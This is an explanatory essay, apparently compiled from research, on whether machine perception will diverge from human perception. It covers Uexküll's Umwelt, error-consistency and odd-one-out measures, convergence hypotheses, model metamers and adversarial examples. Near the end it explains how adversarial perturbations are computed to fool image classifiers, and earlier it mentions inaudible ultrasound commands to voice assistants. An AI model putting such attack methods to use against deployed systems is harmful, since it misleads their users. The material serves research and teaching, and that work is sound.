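# Will machines come to perceive the world very differently from people, and how soon?

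## What a perceptual world is and how two of them are compared

A person and a machine can receive the same photograph or recording and take different things from it. Psychologists and computer scientists now measure such differences, using an idea that comes from biology. Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a Baltic German biologist, argued that every animal lives in its own world, containing only what it senses and acts on. He called this world its Umwelt, the German word for surroundings. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a branch until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. It then lets go, and warmth and touch lead it to a bare patch of skin where it can feed. The colour of the mammal's coat and the sound of its steps make no difference to the tick, though a person standing nearby would notice both.

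A perceptual world is what a person, animal or machine can detect, what it treats as the same or different, and how it groups what it detects. Two perceptual worlds can differ in any one of these respects without differing in the others. Perceptual divergence is a growing difference between the perceptual worlds of people and machines.

The simplest difference between two perceptual worlds is in what each can detect. Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2018), in *People and AI See Things Differently*, point to cameras that register infrared and ultraviolet light and microphones that pick up sound beyond the range of the human ear. Researchers have used ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that people nearby could not hear. People and machines can also detect different things in the same ordinary picture. The optics of the eye blur fine detail before it reaches the brain, while a computer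 receives every pixel exactly as it is stored in the file.

Sameness concerns invariances, the changes that leave a response as it was. For example, a person recognises a cup from the left or the right, in sun or in shade. In *AI's vision problem*, the vision researcher Arryn Robbins gives the example of a hairless Sphynx cat. People see at once that it is a cat despite the missing fur, but an image classifier that relies on surface texture may label it an elephant.

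Grouping concerns which things belong together. Google DeepMind (2025) describes systems that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but still miss that cars and airplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal. People group things differently depending on the task. In another of Robbins's examples, someone packing a box puts a coffee mug wherever it fits, but puts it next to the glasses when filling a cupboard.

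None of this presupposes that machines have experiences. Scholars of Uexküll disagree about whether a machine could have an Umwelt in his full sense, which involves a subject. Rahul Murdeshwar contrasts two of them in an essay for a 2022 lecture series at the University of Tartu. Claus Emmeche doubts that a robot could have the qualitative side of an Umwelt unless it came to organise itself as living matter does. Tessa Leach extends the term to any object on which its surroundings leave an impression, with no mind required. The question of divergence is a functional one about which inputs change a system's response. An experimenter can answer it for a tick or a camera without knowing whether either feels anything, and Emmeche and Leach could accept the same measurements. The question is also separate from that of values. A model whose perception closely matches people's has high perceptual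 alignment, but it may or may not pursue goals that people would approve of.

### How a vision network works

Most of the measurements concern neural networks that classify images. A digital image consists of three numbers for each pixel, and many networks take in images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights, and the last layer produces a score for each category. In training, a program feeds in a labelled photograph, compares the scores with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the right label's score. It repeats this many millions of times.

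The procedure rewards only the correct label. Robbins explains that a network learning to tell cats from elephants has to find visual patterns that lead to the right label. It does not have to learn how the two animals relate to each other or to anything else. If a patch of texture is enough to get the label right, training does not push the network to use shape. Self-supervised learning, by contrast, uses no labels. In one common version, the network has to produce similar numbers for two altered copies of the same photograph. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match 400 million images with the text that accompanied them.

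Each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, called a representation. The list may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Images lie close together in this space if the network treats them as similar, and far apart if it treats them as different. Researchers can therefore inspect the network's groupings directly, whereas they have to infer a person's from what the person says and does.

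Much of this research relies on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs kept out of training for which the network's highest-scoring category matches the label. (A looser version, "top-5" accuracy, counts a success if the label is among the five highest-scoring categories.) Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) write in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that a network first passed human performance on ImageNet a few years earlier. They also cite an estimate that about 6% of the labels are plainly wrong, so near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect agreement with wrong labels. The larger problem for comparing perceptual worlds is that accuracy counts errors without regard to which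 images they fall on, so two observers can have the same score and fail on entirely different pictures.

### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure that compares two observers' errors image by image. They reasoned that observers who use the same strategy should find the same images hard, so a lack of shared errors is evidence of different strategies. Shared errors do not prove a shared strategy, because different strategies can produce the same errors.

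Counting how often two observers agree is not enough. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never make the same mistake. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists developed for comparing raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

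Agreement here means that both observers are right about an image or both are wrong about it. Two different wrong answers count as agreement. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

A kappa of 1 means the observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means one tends to fail where the other succeeds.

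Suppose two observers each classify 100 images and each get 80 right. Both are right on 70 images, both are wrong on 10, and only one is right on the remaining 20, so they agree on 80%. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to both be right on 64 images and both be wrong on 4, an agreement of 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

That is close to the figure for people compared with one another. Geirhos and Narayanappa's team collected 85,120 responses from 90 observers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 everyday categories. The images came from 17 altered sets, such as sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy photographs. From this benchmark, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) takes a human-to-human kappa of about 0.39, while *Low-Pass Filtering Improves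 Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.43. By either estimate, people are far from identical to one another, so a machine would match them with a kappa of around 0.4, not 1.

Machines have mostly stayed below that. The 2020 study used images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. On these, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. On the wider benchmark, the best network that Wolff and colleagues had access to reached 0.28. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test with unusual images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45, depending on the model.

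Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. The two observers in the example, whose kappa is 0.375, behave as if one had copied three of every eight answers from the other.

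When the accuracies differ, kappa is harder to interpret, which matters for any claim about trends. If a person is right on 80% of images and a machine on 95%, they can agree on at most 85%, even when every one of the machine's errors falls on an image the person also got wrong. The expected agreement is 77%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.35. A machine that made no errors would have a kappa of exactly 0 with any person who made some. A falling kappa may therefore show only that the machine has become more accurate than people, not that it works in a stranger way.

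The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, using 400 images gave a margin of error about 0.2 wide from end to end, and they recommend at least 1,000 images. When they recalculated the 2021 results with proper margins of error, the main finding still held that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people. The ranking of the 52 networks was much less certain, because no network could be clearly separated from those ranked next to it.

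Both cautions apply to a recent result. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) asked 45 models, including the large commercial systems that answer in words, to name 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also reached the level of error consistency that people have with each other. Athreya and Malladi hold that accuracy does not constrain kappa, but the cap just described applies whenever a model is much more accurate than people, so it may explain some of the shortfall. It can hardly explain all of it, because several models about as accurate as those four had lower kappa.

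Wolff and colleagues found another way the comparison can mislead. People in the benchmark saw each image only briefly, and human vision is insensitive to fine detail at such short exposures, but the networks received all of it. When the researchers blurred the images before giving them to their best network, without retraining it, its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The blur that worked best was also close to the one that best fits measurements of human contrast sensitivity (how faint a pattern people can still see). The blur lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human level, which probably contributed to the rise in kappa. Still, a fair part of the apparent difference in strategy seems to have been a difference in what people and the network could detect.

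### Odd-one-out judgements

Error consistency can be measured only when answers are right or wrong, and there is no right answer to whether a mug is more like a bowl or a glass. To study grouping, researchers instead show a participant three pictures and ask which one differs most from the other two. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone picks the candelabra, which implies that the cat and dog seem more alike to them than either does to the candelabra. A knife, a table and a candelabra make a harder set, since the table is the only large piece of furniture but the knife is the only one that cuts.

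The largest collection of such judgements uses pictures of 1,854 kinds of object from a database called THINGS. It has grown to 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people, according to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes how to get the matching choice from a network without instructions or extra training. For each pair among the three pictures, the method computes the cosine similarity of the network's representations, which is high when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. The score is the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human one.

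Guessing would score 33%, and no method could match individual choices more than about 67% of the time, because people disagree with each other. The researchers who collected the data calculated that limit by giving 1,000 of the triplets to 25 people each and measuring the spread of answers. A network that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and the best possible score. Some of the disagreement may arise because the task does not specify a purpose. Robbins's mug suggests that people with different purposes in mind would choose differently.

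Other tests deal with simpler kinds of sameness and grouping. Chang Ortega and colleagues use one in which people judge whether they can tell a slightly distorted patch of an image from the original. A model does well if it assigns small differences to the pairs that people cannot tell apart. Athreya and Malladi had models pick the odd one out of three coloured marks of the kind found in charts. The models that grouped colours most like people often did not group objects most like people, so closeness to human perception on one task is weak evidence of closeness on another.

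### Brain recordings and importance maps

Two further measures use a network's internal activity rather than its answers. The first, neural predictivity, is how well that activity predicts recorded brain responses to the same images. Experimenters record from neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, or scan a person's brain, while showing pictures, and run the same pictures through the network. They fit a formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the recorded responses from the network's internal numbers, then test it on pictures left out of the fitting. A public ranking called Brain-Score compares models on this measure and on some behavioural tests. A high ranking does not guarantee human-like errors. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had the best Brain-Score of its time, yet in the 2020 study its kappa with people was 0.066, no better than that of the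 ordinary ResNet-50.

Feature-importance maps show which regions of an image a decision depends on. One source of human maps is ClickMe, a dataset for which participants clicked on the parts of a picture they found informative for recognising the object. To map a network, researchers calculate how strongly each part of the image affects the score of the chosen category. They then rank the regions in both maps, correlate the rankings, and divide the result by the correlation between different people's maps, so that 1 means the network agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other. A network may name a dog correctly and still get a low score if its answer depends on the grass behind the dog while people clicked on the face.

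### Four answers to the question of when

Researchers and forecasters give four answers to the question of when machine perception will become very different from human perception. Some think it already is, and that high accuracy on familiar photographs has hidden the difference. Others expect the change within years, as models improve and take in more kinds of signal. A third group expects it much later, when machines far exceed human ability, and thinks machine perception will stay close to human perception until then. A fourth group thinks it will never happen. The best-known support for this position is the convergence hypothesis, the idea that capable systems trained on the same world come to represent it in increasingly similar ways.

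## Theoretical arguments for convergence and for divergence

In the best-known argument for convergence, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that capable networks come to represent things alike, even if some train on photographs and others on text, because all of them model the one world that produced their data. A photograph of a storm and a sentence about it, for example, record the same event. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Training data are like the shadows, and the researchers think that networks gradually recover the reality behind them.

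The hypothesis is mainly about how networks group things. Two networks count as alike here if they treat the same things as similar, even if the numbers in their representations differ. Those numbers often cannot match, because one network may use a longer list of them than the other.

### Three pressures towards a shared representation

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that networks are trained on a growing number of tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from elephants could rely on texture, outline or nose length. If it must also judge which way the animal is facing, texture alone is not enough. Each added task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many things.

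Capacity is another reason to expect convergence. Small networks may be unable to compute the best representation, and then different networks end up with different approximations to it. Larger networks can compute more functions, so if a best representation exists, more of them should reach it.

Greater capacity could also make networks diverge, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same data, including very convoluted ones. Huh and colleagues therefore add a preference for simple solutions to their argument for convergence. Engineers often encourage simple solutions by penalising large weights, and training seems to favour them even without a penalty. The researchers suggest this preference grows stronger as networks get bigger.

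The argument from capacity assumes that a single best representation exists, which is much of what is in dispute. The argument from tasks applies only to systems that do many different things. Huh and colleagues accept that a program for predicting protein structures may have little in common with one for keeping a car in its lane, and that such narrow programs may do better with shortcuts than with a faithful model of reality.

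### What the networks would converge on

Huh and colleagues also worked out what the shared representation would be in a simplified world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation, and two observations co-occur if they fall close together in time. A contrastive learner, a kind of self-supervised network, receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that co-occurred from random pairs. It gives each observation a list of numbers and scores a pair by the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

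With enough data, the best such learner ends up with

dot product of a and b = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if the two occur together more often than chance would produce, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to keep apart.

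Suppose rain makes up 10% of events and umbrellas 5%, but umbrellas make up 20% of the events near rain. Rain followed by an umbrella accounts for 10% × 20% = 2% of genuine pairs and 10% × 5% = 0.5% of random pairs. If the learner sees equal numbers of both kinds, the odds that such a pair is genuine are 4 to 1, so the PMI of rain and umbrellas is log₂ 4 = 2. Sunglasses also make up 5% of events, but only 1.25% of those near rain, so their PMI with rain is log₂(1/4) = −2. Reading glasses make up 5% of events everywhere, so their PMI with rain is 0. In the learner's representation, rain is most similar to umbrellas, less similar to reading glasses and least similar to sunglasses.

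A second learner receives only text. If the writer has exactly one word for each kind of event and never uses a word for two kinds, the word "umbrella" appears exactly when an umbrella does. The words then have the same frequencies as the events, so the PMI of "rain" and "umbrella" is again 2. The two learners therefore find the same things similar, even though they have seen none of the same data.

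The result depends on that one-to-one match between events and observations, which means that every modality carries the same information about the world. Suppose the writer uses the single word "glasses" for both kinds. Glasses then make up 10% of events overall and 6.25% of those near rain, so their PMI with rain is log₂(0.625), or about −0.68. The learner with photographs has two categories, with PMIs of −2 and 0, while the learner with text has only one. More data will not remove this difference, because the text does not distinguish the two kinds.

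The derivation also assumes that both learners encounter the same events at the same rates, that training finds the best solution, and that the world is smooth enough for dot products to reproduce every PMI value. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations break the one-to-one rule. For example, a sentence cannot convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and a photograph cannot convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a weaker version of their claim, in which the information shared by the two inputs limits how closely the poorer representation can match the richer one. In a preliminary test, language models' representations of captions matched vision models' representations of the pictures better when the captions were more detailed. This is a large concession for perception, because different senses take in different information.

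The idealised result may still hold roughly in practice. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear near each other in small photographs, and compared these estimates with language models' representations of colour words. Both roughly matched a standard chart that arranges colours by how similar they look to people. This is the paper's most direct link to human perception, though the photographs came from cameras designed to suit human eyes.

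Huh and colleagues also measured networks becoming more alike as they improved, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected for network size and found that only agreement about which items are close neighbours held up. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation. It treats each object as having a small set of attributes, and its representation as a weighted sum of those attributes plus some error. Objects that share many attributes end up close together in any good network, but the weights depend on what the network was trained to do, so the wider layout can differ. The error shrinks with experience. In tests on English words, models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and the error seemed to fall with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four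 times as common would have about half the error. If this explanation is right, networks should converge on familiar things before rare ones.

Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that two networks can organise their inputs alike without either representing reality. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in poor light, the correlation alone does not settle whether the state stands for dogs or for dogs and dimly lit horses. Landau and Keren accept that models may share useful statistical structure, and the question of perceptual divergence depends only on that structure. Fodor's problem is still relevant, because two networks can agree about every clear photograph of a dog but differ about what else they treat as a dog.

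### Natural abstraction and the dispute over translation

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar idea by thinking about physics. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) starts from the observation that little of an object's detail matters at a distance. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox, you only need to know how far the gear has turned. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of minds will learn the same ones. Some of these claims could be true without the others. If machines all learned the best summaries but many human concepts were not among them, machines would converge with each other but not with people.

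*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of this research, formalised several of the proofs but criticised the field's progress and methods up to then. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since proved when one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, such as two well-separated pockets of gas in a container, and make the same predictions about them. Each has an internal concept that accounts for everything the two pockets have in common, but the concepts may be different. Alice's concept is "natural" if she could also work it out from either pocket alone. Temperature very nearly qualifies once the gas has settled, because Alice can measure it in either pocket and, once she knows it, can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one pocket from those in the other.

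If Alice's concept is natural, then Bob's concept always contains enough information to work it out. Both pockets carry the temperature, and Bob's concept accounts for everything the pockets share, so the temperature must be recoverable from it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob might use the complete state of either pocket as his concept, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her concept can be worked out from either pocket alone. Small errors in the conditions lead only to small errors in the translation.

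The theorem covers less than the hypothesis. It does not apply to some parts of the world, because no natural concept links them. It also requires the agents to make the same predictions, which excludes a machine that predicts far better than people do. The proof guarantees that a translation exists but puts no limit on how long or difficult it is.

That last gap bears on Wentworth's disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that most of their differences come from disagreeing about whether human concepts translate into a strong AI's internal terms. If they do, and the translation is reasonably short, people can hope to specify what they want. If the translation fails or is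 enormously long, even the machine's concept of "human" may differ from ours. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky's pessimism would then be reasonable, and he would also expect the machine's concepts to become more alien as it became more powerful. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder than his earlier statement. He expects an AI's concepts to have some resemblance to human ones where they serve purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find that an AI has thoughts specifically about electrons. He expects less resemblance in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, a machine that never feels effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He also guessed that more of the disagreement was over whether current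 training methods can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders intend than over its concepts.

On Yudkowsky's ordering, many of a machine's perceptual categories should be among its more humanlike ones, since a dog is part of the environment whoever is looking at it. Categories based on use, such as things to sit on, should be less humanlike. Colours are harder to place because their boundaries depend partly on the human eye.

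The same discussion includes a thought experiment about an AI that models everything, including people, as quantum fields. It could predict what a person would call a chair without having any category of chairs. One commenter asked what such a system would lack if it could always answer in human terms. Another replied that its answers would be reliable only while there was a real person to predict. Otherwise, it would depend on an internal stand-in that had matched human judgements in the past but might not continue to. No real machine could do the computation this model requires, so the practical question is whether there are alternatives to human concepts that a real machine could compute.

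One argument against the extreme view is that a machine would need to share many human concepts to understand and use human science. Without access to those concepts, it would have to rediscover the science through slow experiments.

### Different sensors, bodies and goals

The main argument for divergence extends Uexküll's account of animals to machines. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that what an animal or a network represents depends on what it can sense and do, what it needs, and what resources it has. Bees cannot see red, but they can see ultraviolet and so notice an iridescence on flowers that people miss. More detail is not always better. A human brain would have to be around ten times larger to process the whole visual field as finely as it processes the centre, and an animal that waited for a sharp picture of an approaching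 predator might react too late.

On this account, two observers can differ without either being mistaken. Huh and colleagues' view implies that the differences between networks are mostly shortcomings, which better training should remove. Bosch and colleagues expect differences to follow a pattern and to last. They point out that species differ in ways that suit how they live, and that experience with reading, or even with Pokémon, may create new specialised regions in a person's brain. They also doubt that greater capacity would erase such differences. They think a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not represent the world as a person does.

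Two systems that are otherwise identical can form different categories if their goals differ. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary game. Two programs see the same grid of 36 squares and can turn any square black or white. The first scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The second scores points for black squares in a central block and white squares around the edge. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably form categories for top and bottom, and the second for centre and edge.

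Defenders of natural abstraction replied that narrow programs like these learn only some concepts, whereas a general-purpose agent needs nearly all of them. If the two programs shared a board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. By the same reasoning, a machine that has to deal with people will need human categories, even if it also has others. The defenders also argued that different senses only delay convergence. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both once their science was good enough.

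The infrared example is better evidence for shared concepts than for shared perception. People understand infrared and can view it through a camera that turns heat into visible colours, but they ordinarily see a room without it. A machine with an infrared sensor could use it all the time. General ability might therefore lead people and machines to the same physics even if they still notice different things.

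### Accuracy beyond the human level

A machine might also have to depart from human perception to become more accurate. Suppose doctors judge a scan by a few visible signs that, used perfectly, would give the right diagnosis 90% of the time. A machine that is right 95% of the time must be using other information. But if doctors are right only 80% of the time because they are tired or inconsistent, a machine could reach 90% with the same signs, so outperforming doctors is not enough to show that it uses anything else.

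*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, gives several reasons why AI systems might move away from human concepts as they improve. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people's ways may reflect their own needs and brains. Better predictions may also require concepts that people have not invented, especially if the world is fundamentally unlike their picture of it. The essay suggests that weak systems use confused categories, better ones use more human categories, and systems beyond the human level use increasingly alien ones.

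The essay makes an exception for perception. There may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people use, so a machine could surpass people at this without its category of dogs becoming any stranger. In physics, by contrast, people have replaced their basic concepts since ancient Greece, while their concept of a dog has stayed much the same.

This exception is reasonable where people decide the right answer, but weaker where the answer is a fact about the world, such as whether a tumour will spread, because nothing then favours the features that people notice. Even with dogs, the exception applies more to the category than to how a network recognises it, since the network can reach the human answer through texture or background.

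### Whether people could understand an alien category

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that an AI's outputs could have meanings that no human language can express. They imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. As examples of it, the AI points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor could be a parasite, but it could also be a real cause that fits none of the categories people have, such as disease or violence.

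In that case people would at least know that the AI was sorting things into a category. A map-making AI that was free to redesign its own methods might go further and combine space, time and politics in one diagram that nobody could recognise as a map. Even when an AI outputs familiar words, such as "Lucie is high risk", it may not mean by them what a person would. Cappelen and Dever suggest that whatever gives an AI's words their meaning may itself be unfamiliar, such as the way an internet archive collected the AI's training text.

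Cappelen and Dever argue that people may not always be able to interpret an AI as they would a stranger, by working out what it believes and wants. The AI may have no beliefs or desires, and even if it does, people may have no category that matches the one it uses. They still think communication is possible. People might look for a near equivalent of their own, much as "I am in pain" conveys most of what "ouch" does without being the same kind of utterance. Or they might adopt the AI's category under a new word, such as "gloobish". If the word just means "whatever makes the AI's red light flash", people can use it without understanding the category any better. To acquire the concept, they would have to connect the word to the world in whatever way gives the AI's output its meaning, which may be hard to discover.

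The argument shows that alien content is possible, but it gives little reason to think that most machine categories are alien, or that people could never learn the ones that are. If people could learn to pick out gloobish things from enough examples, the concept would stop being alien.

### The pull of human data

The best general reply to the arguments for divergence is that machines learn from human material, as Bosch and colleagues themselves say. People take the photographs that machines learn from, mostly of places where people live, and choose the names for what is in them. Engineers also borrow ideas from the brain when they design networks. Huh and colleagues add that many developers aim for human-like reasoning and performance. Language may have a particularly strong effect, since learning to use a word well may involve learning the concept behind it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*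 treats this idea as partly correct.

If this explanation is right, it also weakens the evidence for convergence. Networks that resemble people because they learned from people's photographs do not show that every capable system would come to perceive the world the same way. Bosch and colleagues propose testing this by training networks on data that is much less human, such as echolocation or smell, and seeing whether the similarity remains. They expect to find separate clusters, each suited to different circumstances.

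Training on human data makes machines perceive more as people do, but only to a degree. A network trained on human labels can still rely on cues that people don't use, and the effect should weaken as machines learn more from instruments or from their own actions and less from what people have photographed and written.

### Agreement among machines and agreement with people

Machines could converge completely with each other without converging with people. In the example of rain and glasses, the two kinds of glasses could stand for two kinds of object that differ only in infrared. Two machines with infrared sensors would both get PMI values of −2 and 0, while people, who see only one kind of object, would get a single value of −0.68. As the machines improved, their values would move closer to each other but no closer to people's.

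Huh and colleagues argue that convergence could include people, because brains and networks face the same basic problem of finding structure in images and sounds, and people train vision networks on tasks like those human vision evolved to perform. A common endpoint is therefore plausible where the inputs and tasks are alike. But human vision may not be near the best possible solution, because it evolved under limits on energy and speed that machines do not share. A solution that is simple for a network may also not be simple for a brain. For example, many vision networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, and Bosch and colleagues note that a brain cannot do this.

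Machines may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 means identical structure. Some of the models' similarity therefore seems to come from their shared design. The size of that effect is uncertain, because wide networks tend to score high on this measure even when their contents are unrelated.

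### What the arguments imply about timing

Some of these arguments link divergence to how capable machines become, and others to what machines sense and learn from, but none gives a date.

| Argument | When machines should be closer to people | When they should be further away |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic representation | As networks grow and take on more tasks, if they have the same information as people | When they have information people lack, or if human perception is far from the shared endpoint |
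| Natural abstraction | As general ability rises, and later if their senses are unlike people's | At high ability, if the hypothesis is false |
| Sensors, bodies and goals | While their data and tasks come from people | Whenever those change, at any level of ability |
| Accuracy beyond the human level | Up to roughly human accuracy | Once the cues people use are exhausted, on one task at a time |
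| Alien content | No prediction | Possible whenever a machine forms its own categories |

Two kinds of machine would help to decide between these arguments. One is a system far more capable than people that learned almost entirely from human photographs and text. Its perception should still be close to people's if the training data matter most, but should have begun to diverge if greater accuracy requires new cues. The other is a system of modest ability with unfamiliar sensors and a task no person performs. Bosch and colleagues would expect its perception to be alien from the start and to stay that way, while defenders of natural abstraction would expect its concepts to become more familiar as it became more capable.

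## Experiments with altered and synthetic images and sounds

A person and a network can both answer "cat" when shown an ordinary photograph of one while relying on different cues, such as the outline, the fur or the sofa underneath. Photographs like this are therefore a poor test of whether the two perceive alike. Experimenters instead alter photographs and recordings, or make new ones from scratch, so that different ways of perceiving lead to different answers.

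### Model metamers

A screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and people cannot tell the mixture from pure yellow light because both produce the same response in the eye. Vision scientists call lights that contain different wavelengths but look the same colour metamers, and use them to find out which differences the eye discards. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to machines. Their model metamers are synthetic images and sounds to which a network responds almost exactly as it does to natural ones.

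To make one, the researchers feed the network a natural image, such as a photograph of a bear, and record the activity in one layer. They then feed in an image of random noise and measure how much the layer's activity differs from what the photograph produced. They calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect this difference, and shift every pixel in the direction that reduces it. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. After many repetitions, the image produces nearly the same activity as the photograph, but it does not have to look like a bear.

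Two images that match at one layer of these networks also match at every later layer, because later layers receive no other input. The network therefore gives both images the same label, even though its earlier layers may respond to them differently. The researchers accepted a metamer only if it received the same label as the original and matched it far more closely than two random training examples match each other.

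They then asked people what the metamers showed, not whether they looked identical to the originals, because people notice many differences that don't affect whether something is a bear. If a network ignored only the changes that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise its metamers. When they cannot, the network must be treating some images as the same when people treat them as different.

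In the first experiment, 22 people sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories. The metamers came from five networks trained on ImageNet, including the two that then ranked highest at predicting brain responses. Metamers from early layers looked much like the originals, but people recognised fewer of those from later layers. They sorted metamers from the last layers correctly only slightly more often than the 6% expected from guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

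A second experiment, with 21 people and five networks trained on larger collections of images, gave the same result. So did an experiment with two speech-recognition networks, in which 20 people heard two-second clips and chose from a list of 793 words the one spoken in the middle of the clip. Metamers from late layers sound like noise, and people's recognition of them fell sharply.

Feather and colleagues tested two possible explanations: that the networks had learned from labels, which children mostly do without, and that they relied too much on texture. People could also hardly recognise the late-layer metamers of four self-supervised networks, which used no labels. Metamers were just as hard to recognise when they came from networks trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks, which makes texture a less useful clue.

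Other networks could not recognise most of the metamers either. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, a metamer made for one network was as unrecognisable to a second network as it was to people. The metamers that people recognised more easily also tended to be the ones that other networks recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This is probably because training rewards correct answers on photographs and places few limits on responses to the vast number of images that no camera produces. Two networks may respond differently to those images by accident.

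Metamers show that a network's invariances can be extremely unlike a person's, but these strange invariances also differ between the networks. Metamers are therefore weaker evidence for a shared alien perception than they first appear. The results are also compatible with the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe, because two networks could treat the same photographs as similar but not the same patterns of noise.

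The test also works in only one direction, because researchers can calculate which changes to an image do not affect a network's activity but cannot do the same for a person's brain. It therefore finds changes that people notice but that do not affect networks, and can miss the reverse. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses people's responses to guide the search for human metamers.

### Adversarial examples

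A metamer is a large change that leaves a network's response unchanged, while an adversarial example is a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give a different answer. To create an adversarial example, an attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the score of the correct label, then shifts each pixel a tiny amount in that direction.

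These shifts can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose an image has 150,000 numbers, and changing any one by a barely measurable amount moves a label's score by 0.0001. If the changes go in random directions, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.04 (0.0001 × √150,000). If they all go in the harmful direction, it moves by 15 (0.0001 × 150,000). Real networks do not add up their inputs this simply, but the example shows why random noise of the same strength usually does little harm.

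In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT attributed adversarial examples to faint patterns in photographs that people do not notice but that do help predict the right label. On this account, the network is not simply defective. It was trained only to get labels right, so it uses these patterns, and an attacker can fool it by adding the patterns that go with cats to a photograph of a dog.

In one experiment, researchers altered photographs slightly so that a network would label each one wrongly, then gave each photograph that wrong label. For example, a photograph of a dog with imperceptible cat patterns was now labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on these photographs, and it classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It could have learned to do so only if the imperceptible patterns also occurred in real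 photographs of cats.

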